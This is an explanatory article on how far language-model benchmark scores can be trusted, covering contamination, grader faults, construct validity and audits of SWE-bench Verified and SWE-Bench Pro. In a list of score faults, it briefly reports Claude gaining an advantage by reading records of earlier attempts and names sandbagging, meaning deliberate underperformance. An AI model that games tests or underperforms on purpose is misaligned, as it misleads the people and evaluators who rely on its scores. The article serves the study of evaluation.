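# Validity of language-model benchmarks: contamination, narrow test design and comparison with aviation and automotive certification

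## What a benchmark score is and what people use it to claim

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text, including computer code. Developers, buyers and regulators use benchmark scores, such as 80%, to compare models. People also treat a score as evidence that a model can do something broader, such as reason mathematically or do a software engineer's work. How well the score supports that claim depends on which tasks were chosen, how the answers were marked, what was in the model's training data and how the test was run. Language-model developers mostly choose their own tests, whereas aircraft and car makers must pass tests required by law.

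### How a language model is trained

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text from the internet. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, so that the model predicts the text better.

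Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of examples from the domain they care about. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and receives a reward for the good ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs correctly. Training with automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

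Test material can enter at any of these stages. Many benchmarks are on public websites, so the text collected for pretraining may include their questions and answers. Reinforcement learning needs many problems with checkable answers, and benchmark items are problems of this kind. Developers also train models on text that other models have written, so a test question that one model has learned can end up in another's training data. Contamination means that a model's training data contains a benchmark's items or answers, or close variants of them.

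Fine-tuning on problems that resemble a benchmark's questions can also raise a model's score, even if none of the questions are copied. *TinyGSM* (2023) used an OpenAI model to write word problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Fine-tuning a small model on them raised its GSM8K score from 44.6% to 68.2%. The higher score shows that the model improved at this kind of problem, but the score alone cannot show how much it improved at other kinds of mathematics.

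### Items, graders and scores

A benchmark consists of items, which are questions or tasks, and a grader, which decides whether each answer is right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of Claude, sorts graders into code, models and people. Code can compare an answer with a key or run tests on a program. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it may reject a good answer in an unexpected form. A second language model can grade open-ended work, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human judgments. Human experts give the most trusted judgments and cost the most.

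Exact matching, which counts an answer only if it agrees with the key, is the most common scoring method and takes the fewest resources. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. It found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, 17.1% on a model as judge, and 13.0% on human ratings.

A metric turns the graded answers into a score. The usual metric is the share of items answered correctly, so a model that solves 400 items out of 500 scores 80%. Because a model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, the score also depends on how many attempts are allowed and whether one or all of them must succeed. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding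 every time is pᵏ. With p at 0.75 and three attempts, these chances are about 98% and 42%. The chance of at least one success is the right measure for a user who can try several answers and keep the one that works, while a customer-service system that must be right every time should be measured by its chance of succeeding on every attempt.

Besides the number of attempts, the run conditions include the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and the software around the model, called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold passes instructions to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as opening a file, and returns the results. A published score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together.

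### From an ability to a claim

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as an argument that starts from an ability, which they call the phenomenon, and ends in a claim about it. The designers choose a task to represent the ability and a metric to score the task, and the result serves as evidence for the claim.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues created GSM8K to study multi-step mathematical reasoning (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). It contains about 8,500 word problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the solver must work out that each person gets six. The metric is exact match on the final number.

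The OpenAI team fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on the training problems, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When it was fine-tuned to give the final answer without writing out the steps, it solved 5.2%. From results like these and the low scores of much larger models, the team concluded that the language models of 2021 struggled with multi-step mathematical reasoning.

Each step from the score to the claim rests on an assumption. The conclusion is about mathematical reasoning, but the problems require nothing beyond early algebra. The grader checks only the final number, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning. They also estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained errors serious enough to invalidate them, a small share that becomes important once models get nearly everything else right. Psychologists faced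 the same difficulty with personality tests and coined the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it is said to measure.

### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench is much closer to real work than GSM8K. It draws on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A project's users report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and programmers respond with proposed code changes called pull requests. A repository contains a project's code and its history.

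To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 items.

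For each item, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it was before the fix. The issue text averages 195 words and the codebase 438,000 lines. The model has to write a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The human patches changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is finding where to make the change.

The grader applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests that the model was not given. The first group fails on the original code and passes after the human fix. The second passes both before and after that fix, and catches patches that break something else. An item counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of items resolved. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

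One item comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue describes a crash in the function kernS when it is given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test calls kernS with the same expression and checks that it returns the correct expression. A model may repair the function in any way, provided that this test and the older ones pass.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that some SWE-bench issue descriptions were too vague to act on and that some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the items. Three developers separately rated each item from 0 to 3 for the vagueness of its description and the unfairness of its tests. OpenAI removed any item that received even one rating of 2 or 3 or had another serious fault, which eliminated 68.3% of those reviewed. It then built the 500-item SWE-bench Verified from the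 remainder, including as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original benchmark with the best available scaffold, and 33.2% of Verified. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but GPT-4o and its scaffolds also did better among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that unfair items had lowered the original score.

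A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified means that the model, with a certain scaffold, produced patches that passed the hidden tests for 400 of 500 past issues in 12 open-source Python projects. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 issues would take a developer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. The benchmark does not test the design of new systems or work in other programming languages.

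The best published score on *SWE-bench Verified* had reached 80.9% by February 2026. That month OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination. The research group Epoch AI, which runs its own tests of models, now labels its page on the benchmark "Flawed".

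### Who builds benchmarks and who relies on them

Academic groups, AI laboratories and specialist companies build most benchmarks. Researchers at Princeton and Chicago created SWE-bench, and OpenAI created GSM8K. Vals AI, the evaluation company behind *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, creates many of its own tests and runs them on models from competing laboratories. A laboratory may also help build a benchmark that it uses to test its own models. OpenAI helped select the items in SWE-bench Verified, reported its models' scores on them and later advised other developers to stop using the benchmark.

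Laboratories also report results on tests that outsiders cannot inspect. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5. When OpenAI launched the model, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal software benchmark, against 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI did not describe the items or how it had vetted them, and gave no results for competitors' models.

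Model launches are the most visible use of benchmark scores. When Anthropic released two models in November 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) put record benchmark results in the headline, next to a price cut. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also has a section on performance, but it opens with particular accomplishments, including a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. Such an accomplishment shows that a model can do something at least once, while a benchmark is supposed to measure how often it succeeds across many comparable tasks.

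Buyers also use benchmark scores, and Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation, concludes that the model can take over sorting bug reports and reorganises a team around it, even though the benchmark contains no such task. An article in Fortune (2025) had already warned companies that choosing a model by leaderboard alone could waste money and miss errors specific to their field.

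Some safety decisions also depend on benchmarks. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified for its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models. In 2024, OpenAI used the benchmark as one of several tests to judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk for acting autonomously.

The European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks in several places, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission. The researchers expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", a category that brings extra duties, and to help show that high-risk systems are accurate and secure.

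Benchmark scores have also influenced funding for AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the AI methods of the day did no better than simple statistics on a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark run by a US defence research agency. The result contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network's victory on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, helped to restore it.

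The harm from an inaccurate score depends on how the score is used. A score that is too high leads a buyer to pay for an ability the model lacks. In a safety assessment, a score that is too low is often more dangerous, because a hazardous ability may go unnoticed. OpenAI said it rebuilt SWE-bench because the original underestimated models' abilities.

### How a score can mislead

Several faults push a score up:

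- Contamination lets a model recall an answer that it would otherwise have to work out.
- A lenient grader accepts wrong answers, or right answers that the model reached by faulty reasoning.
- A badly isolated test leaves shortcuts open, as when Anthropic found Claude gaining an advantage on some internal tasks by reading records of earlier attempts.
- A developer can try many run conditions and publish only the best result.

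Others push it down:

- A strict grader rejects good answers: on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% after staff repaired the grading and the tasks and loosened the scaffold.
- A vague item leaves out a requirement that the grader enforces.
- A weak scaffold hides ability, and GPT-4's results on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.
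- A model can find a solution that the designers did not foresee, as Opus 4.5 did when it "failed" a flight-booking task by finding the customer a better option.
- Developers can train or instruct a model to underperform on purpose, a practice known as sandbagging.

An accurate score can also mislead. The tasks may cover only a narrow part of the claimed ability, so the claim overstates what the score shows. When a model is already near the maximum score, even a large improvement raises its score little or not at all. The difference between two models' scores may be no larger than chance would produce, and a model that does well on the test may not do well on work outside it.

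Errors that lower benchmark scores do not reliably cancel errors that raise them. In SWE-bench Verified, some tests check for details that the issue never mentions, which lowers the scores of models that have only the issue to work from. OpenAI found evidence that models exposed to the original fixes in training were more likely to pass, because they already had the missing details. A model that has seen the fixes can therefore outrank one that is better at programming but has not seen them.

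## Checking that the tasks represent the ability claimed

A high score can be poor evidence of an ability if the tasks do not represent that ability, even when the model has never seen the test and the grader makes no mistakes. This is a question of construct validity, where the "construct" is the unobservable trait or ability that the test is supposed to measure. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

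A benchmark such as GSM8K can be valid for a claim about skill at school arithmetic but invalid for a broader claim.

### Kinds of validity

Face validity is how much a test looks like a reasonable measure of an ability. SWE-bench has high face validity as a test of bug fixing because many of its items are real bug reports. Face validity is only a first check, since a test can look right and still measure something else.

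A test has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, includes questions on geography. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 84.9% of these questions concern North America or Europe. A model could do well on them while knowing little about Africa or Asia.

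Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the setting in which people will use the model. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, wrote 500 calculation questions as ordinary users might phrase them and gave them to chatbots through the usual interfaces. One question is what a deposit of $50,000 at 5% interest, compounded weekly, will be worth after 18 months. This question is closer to most people's use of a chatbot than an olympiad problem is.

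A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance. If SWE-bench Verified has predictive validity for a software company, the models that score higher on it will fix more of that company's bugs.

A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if its results differ from those of tests of other abilities. For example, two mathematics benchmarks should rank models in roughly the same order, and a history benchmark should rank them somewhat differently.

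Convergent validity is hard to establish for language models because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied a statistical method that psychologists use to extract underlying abilities from people's test scores. For language models, it produced one dominant factor that appeared to reflect model size. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore correlate closely even if the benchmarks test different abilities. Kearns's own method estimates the effect of size separately, and it predicted scores on new tasks better than an earlier method based on size trends.

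The "calculation error" rate that the organisers of the FinReason Cup 2026, a financial reasoning contest, published for each entry is an example of poor discriminant validity. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) shows that many of these errors were on cases where the right answer was a reported figure with its sign reversed. Two entries shared first place, and at least 11 of the 12 "calculation errors" for one and at least 12 of the 13 for the other were on cases that required no arithmetic. The systems may have picked the wrong figure from the data, which is a different weakness.

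### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers address these matters. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced them to 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen out irrelevant papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these, kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

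A second reviewer read a random sample of 46 papers. Agreement between the reviewers averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For a yes-or-no question, this means the two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time, so the percentages below are approximate.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
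| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes items from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Chooses at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the benchmarks that defined their subject, 47.8% tested something whose definition experts dispute, such as "harmlessness". Two benchmarks of harmlessness may therefore measure different things. The 53.4% figure is generous because the reviewers counted arguments as well as data. A benchmark could qualify if its designer explained that the tasks came from real programming work.

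The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified, and everything published after 2024. Researchers have since run experiments on several of the faults it describes and built tools for finding them, such as *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests. Benchmark designers seem to have changed their habits less. In April 2026, Jiang and colleagues wrote that the construct validity of many benchmarks had yet to improve and that few studies examined it directly.

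Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, which is also available as an interactive web page. It recommends that designers:

- define the ability precisely and state which parts of it the benchmark leaves out;
- measure that ability alone, and check whether instructions or answer formats affect the score;
- choose items that represent the full range of relevant tasks;
- explain the limitations of any data they reuse;
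- check for contamination and keep some items private;
- report sample sizes and uncertainty when comparing models;
- study the errors that models make, to see whether they come from a lack of the ability;
- justify the choice of tasks and scoring.

The team does not expect every benchmark to meet every point. It suggests publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each omission.

### Items chosen for convenience

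A benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. Some benchmarks use convenience sampling, which means using whatever items are easy to obtain. According to the review's results, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% partly, although the review's recommendations give 27.0% as the total.

Many mathematics benchmarks take problems from the AIME, an American school contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so Bean and colleagues warn that a model's score on these problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Other benchmarks also use mostly small numbers. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that 94.9% of the numbers in GSM8K and 98.0% of those in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, were below 1,000.

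In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google asked models to add two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models of 2025, became less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most of the models tested already made errors at 20 digits. In many cases, the model had shifted one number sideways before adding or had made a mistake in carrying a one. These two mistakes accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini's. Multiplication was harder. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit numbers, but every model failed at 15 digits.

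Few people need to add 20-digit numbers, but everyday calculations often involve awkward decimals. The five chatbots that Herambourg and colleagues tested in October 2025 correctly answered between 45% and 63% of the questions in the ORCA benchmark. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors and miscalculation for 33%. The marking was strict. ChatGPT-5 got no credit for valuing a $50,000 deposit at $53,908.65 instead of $53,892.27, an error of 0.03%. Several of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, a calculator website with a commercial interest in showing that chatbots miscalculate.

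Such errors matter less when a model can use a calculator or write a program. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly avoided them when it could run code, although it sometimes failed to run it or copied the result wrongly. Strong recent models also make few errors on some applied problems. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering calculations, the five best models together lost only 231 points over 11,250 responses, including 71 on responses with no readable final answer.

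When test problems use numbers that are easy to calculate with, scores overstate how well a model can calculate unaided. The scores are less misleading as evidence of whether a model can set up a problem correctly, or of how well it performs with a calculator.

### Clues in multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice items are easy to grade, but the options can reveal the answer. One option may be longer or more carefully worded than the others, or two may be so similar that neither can be right. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested models on the options alone, without the question. GPT-5 Mini picked the right answer 43% of the time, and 49% when it could reason first.

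A model that answers correctly from the options alone may sometimes be using real knowledge. Given the names of four chemical elements, for example, it may guess the question and answer it correctly. *BenchMarker* therefore includes a prompt that tells the model to answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question, so that a grader can compare the guess with the original.

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the reading passages from RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Without the passages, the models kept 57% of their accuracy on average.

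The same researchers devised a way to measure how much models gain by ruling out bad options. They took five four-option questions about one passage, combined all 20 options into a single list, and had the model match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answers should do equally well in both versions, but one that relies on rejecting implausible options should do worse with the longer list, because each option was written to be a plausible answer to some question about the passage. The longer list also reduces the chance of guessing all five answers correctly from (1/4)⁵, or one in 1,024, to 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about one in 1.9 million.

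On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages, the pooled list lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 95.5% to 92.3%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The ranking also changed, with gpt-oss-120b going from 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B on the ordinary multiple-choice items to 2.1 points behind on the pooled ones. To test whether the longer list itself caused the drop, Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages. Every text model then scored at least as well as on the ordinary items.

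These results suggest that the strongest models gain least from the options, but Eltahir and colleagues ran the models with little or no reasoning before the answer. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models scored well above their free-text results when they could reason after seeing the options, evidently because reasoning let them use the clues in those options.

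Clues in the answer options of multiple-choice questions raise scores, but careful writing can remove them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested the four-option items in LEXam, a legal benchmark, and found that models could not answer them from the options alone. The paper attributes this to how the options are written, not to the subject.

### Answer formats that test something else

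In Bean and colleagues' review, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. A model may solve the problem but format the answer incorrectly, or having to use the format may make its solution worse.

Requiring a specific output format can hide a model's ability to solve the problems. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), three small open-weight models and GPT-4o solved 77% to 85% of GSM8K problems. None of them produced valid JSON unless the prompt explained the format, so a grader that accepted only JSON would have given all four a zero.

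Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) studied the second problem in *The Format Tax*. They used a model to grade the mathematics items, so that correct answers in unusual markup still counted. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B solved 84.0% of competition problems when it could answer in any form. Its accuracy fell by 9.1 points on average when the prompt asked for JSON. When the software also blocked any output that broke the format's rules, the drop was 15.6 points. All six open-weight models in the study lost accuracy on average. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing from the request alone. Letting a model solve the problem first and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss.

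Researchers disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it lowers scores more. Lee and colleagues found that the request lowered open-weight models' scores by 3.9 points on average and that enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, for three open-weight models on GSM8K, the request had little effect, while enforcement lowered scores by between 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K is easier than competition mathematics, which may explain some of the difference. A designer can find out which part matters more on a particular benchmark only by running each model with and without the format.

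A required answer format can also leave a model no room to write out its reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini had to answer hard mathematics problems by filling in the fields of a function call. The model wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy was 10%.

Format requirements usually lower a score, and whether that is a fault depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. A company that will feed a model's answers into other software needs valid JSON, so a badly formatted answer is a failure for that use. SWE-bench fails any patch that the grader cannot apply, even if the patch contains the right idea. That is reasonable in a test of bug fixing, but not in a test of whether a model understands the bug.

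### One language and one message

Most benchmarks are in English or a few other widely used languages. Gevers and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on benchmarks in languages with less training text, such as Uhura, which covers six African languages. An English score therefore overstates what speakers of many other languages can expect. Translating an English benchmark is an easy remedy, but bad translations can make the new score too low, and the questions may keep their original cultural setting. About 28% of MMLU questions involve culture-specific knowledge, mostly of Western cultures.

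Most benchmarks also give the model a task once and mark the result. Eriksson and colleagues criticise this one-time testing because people and other software now interact with models repeatedly. A developer who receives a vague bug report can ask its author what it means, but a model taking SWE-bench cannot, so its score may be lower than its performance in supervised work would justify. Scores can also be too high, because an early misunderstanding in a long conversation can affect everything that follows, and a test with a single message will miss this. Herambourg and colleagues sometimes told a chatbot its answer was wrong and asked it to try again, but left these second attempts out of the ORCA scores.

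### Narrowing a claim to fit the benchmark

Suppose a model scores 95% on GSM8K and its developer announces that it "reasons mathematically". The table begins with that claim and lists successively narrower versions, ending with one the benchmark supports.

| Claim | Why GSM8K does not support it |
|---|---|
| The model reasons mathematically. | The problems need only basic arithmetic in two to eight steps. There are no proofs. |
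| The model reasons correctly about school word problems. | The grader checks the final number and ignores the reasoning. |
| The model finds the right answer to school word problems. | The problems are all in English, and about 95% of the numbers are below 1,000. |
| The model finds the right answer to school word problems in English with mostly small numbers. | The result depends on the prompt, the number of attempts and whether the model has a calculator. |
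| With the stated prompt and tools and one attempt per problem, the model finds the right answer to about 95% of such problems. | GSM8K supports this claim, provided that the model has not learned the test items in training. |

The final claim is less impressive, but it gives a school some evidence about whether a model can help mark arithmetic homework. A bank that wants to check loan calculations can also see that it needs another test. Bean and colleagues similarly consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want more explanation wherever its results are taken as evidence of logical reasoning.

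The developer could justify a broader claim by testing the model with larger numbers, marking its working as well as its answers, and adding problems from other branches of mathematics. A harder benchmark also helps, though the wording of its problems can still affect the score. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 71.7% of a set of olympiad problems in their original form and 68.2% after researchers modified them.

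Claims that a model lacks an ability also need checking. GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems, found that the scores of 25 models fell, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for four of the eight changes. The evidence for those four models fits a difficulty with larger numbers better than an inability to reason.

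### Evidence-centred design

Evidence-centred design, which Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed for educational testing, starts with a claim and builds the test to support it, rather than narrowing the claim to fit an existing test. *Generative AI as a Design Variable* (2026) describes the method as three linked parts. The student model sets out what a person should know or be able to do. The evidence model specifies which observations would support that claim. The task model describes tasks that will produce those observations, and the conditions for carrying them out. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), the purpose is to connect every component, from the task to the reported score, to an explicit argument about what the test measures.

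*ECBD* (2024) adapts the method to language-model benchmarks and divides the work into five modules: the ability to be measured, the content of the items, how the model is set up to answer them, how the items are assembled into a test, and the evidence drawn from the answers. In each module, designers must describe their choices, justify them, and support the justification with evidence. A designer who chose multiple-choice items, for instance, would have to explain why they suit the ability and show that models cannot answer them from the options alone.

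The experiment by Shrestha and colleagues illustrates the approach, although they did not call it by that name. They tested whether models choose the right steps in a word problem regardless of the size of the numbers. An ordinary GSM8K score cannot show this, because a wrong method and a slip in multiplication both count as wrong answers. They had GPT-4o convert each wrong solution into a short computer program that followed the same steps, and ran the program. If it produced the right answer, the steps were sound and the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. In a manual check of 200 solutions, this procedure had classified 197 correctly.

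The tasks were 100 GSM8K problems with their numbers replaced by random ones at six scales, the largest running from one million to ten million. The steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same, but eight of the nine models made more logical errors as the numbers grew. From the smallest scale to the largest, the rate of logical errors rose by 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, a small model. The exception was GPT-4o, whose rate barely changed.

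Evidence-centred design takes more work than collecting exam questions, and even a well-argued design can contain bad items. Makers of educational tests therefore try out their items on a sample of people before using them. Jiang and colleagues want benchmark designers to do the same with models and publish the results for every item. They have set up a public collection of such data called OpenEval. An item that strong models fail more often than weak ones should be checked, because it may test something unrelated to the rest of the benchmark or its answer key may be wrong.

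## Checking the questions, the answer key and the grader

Some of a benchmark's items may be faulty even when its tasks suit the claim. An item audit checks for vague questions, wrong answer keys and unfair graders. It can begin with automatic checks, but most faults are found only by comparing an item's instructions with what its grader rewards.

### Testing the grader with known answers

The easiest check is to give the grader answers already known to be right. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found a serious bug this way (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026). They were scoring models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with the LM Evaluation Harness, a program for running benchmarks. The scoring rule should accept any final answer mathematically equivalent to the reference answer, but MATH's own reference solutions scored only about 70%.

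Schaeffer and colleagues worked with the program's developers to fix the bug, and the reference solutions then scored 100%. They warn that scores computed on the affected MATH test before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. The bug lowered scores, and a model that copied every reference solution would have appeared to fail almost a third of the problems.

Running the reference solutions also exposes items that fail for technical reasons. Epoch AI leaves 16 of the 500 items out of its SWE-bench Verified runs because they do not work reliably on its computers. Some tests need internet access, for example, and others need conflicting software versions. Excluding these items could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and the real effect is much smaller. Without them, GPT-5 Mini's score on another group's leaderboard would fall only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

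SWE-bench includes only items whose human-written fix passes the tests, but this does not show whether the tests would also accept a correct fix that differs from the human one. Someone has to read the tests to find that out.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, which was slow by earlier standards. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the items were causing the remaining failures. It ran o3, one of its reasoning models, on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 items that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each item. If any of them reported a fault, another team checked it.

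The reviewers found faults in 82 of the 138 items, or 59.4%. In 49 items (35.5%), the tests were so strict that they rejected many correct fixes. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

An item from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has an overly strict test. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of other programs. The issue is a request for pyreverse to read type hints, notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made the change added a function called `get_annotation`. This name doesn't appear in the issue, but the hidden test file imports the function by name. If a model writes a working fix but gives its function a different name, Python stops with an import error before running any test in that file.

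An item from SymPy, the algebra library, has tests for requirements that the issue doesn't state. The issue concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function leaves out the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The human programmer fixed this and two other reported problems in one pull request, and the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the problem described in the issue but fail the tests for the other two.

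Both kinds of fault lower scores. The figure of 59.4% applies only to items that o3 had trouble with, and the 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is still above the error rate of 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

OpenAI did not audit the 362 items that o3 solved consistently. The tests for these items can be passed, but some may be so lenient that they accept bad patches. An audit that starts with a model's failures will mostly find faults that lower scores, because models tend to pass items with lenient tests.

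The developers who rated the items in 2024 could spot an overly strict test only by thinking of correct fixes that the original programmer had not written. By 2026, reviewers could look for such tests among the items o3 had repeatedly failed.

### The highest fair score

If the 82 faulty items are impossible and the other 418 are sound, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The model with the best published score, 80.9%, failed almost one item in five. If it passed none of the faulty items, it solved 96.8% of the sound ones (80.9 ÷ 83.6) and had almost no room left to improve.

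A model can score above 83.6% because some faulty items can still be solved. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that its reviewers considered nearly impossible. One of these items comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, which suggests that its training data included information about the change.

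A model that solved those 31 items and all 418 sound ones would score 89.8%. The 6.2 points from the 31 items would be poor evidence of programming skill, because they would depend on guessing or remembering details that the issues leave out.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, built it from 41 software projects. According to Scale Labs' page *SWE-Bench Pro*, the human solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files. Engineers set up the software for each project, experts rewrote the task descriptions and added lists of requirements, and reviewers checked the tests. Of the 1,865 items, 731 are public.

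The best score on the public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automatic filter processed each item's instructions, tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 items as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these items reviewed in two separate ways.

In one review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, explored each project's code, ran the tests and studied the failed attempts. They repeated this several times per item, and a researcher made the final decision. The review found that 200 of the 731 items (27.4%) were broken.

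In the other review, five software engineers examined each flagged item. They judged it from the task description, the tests and the human solution before they looked at the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken items, or 34.1%.

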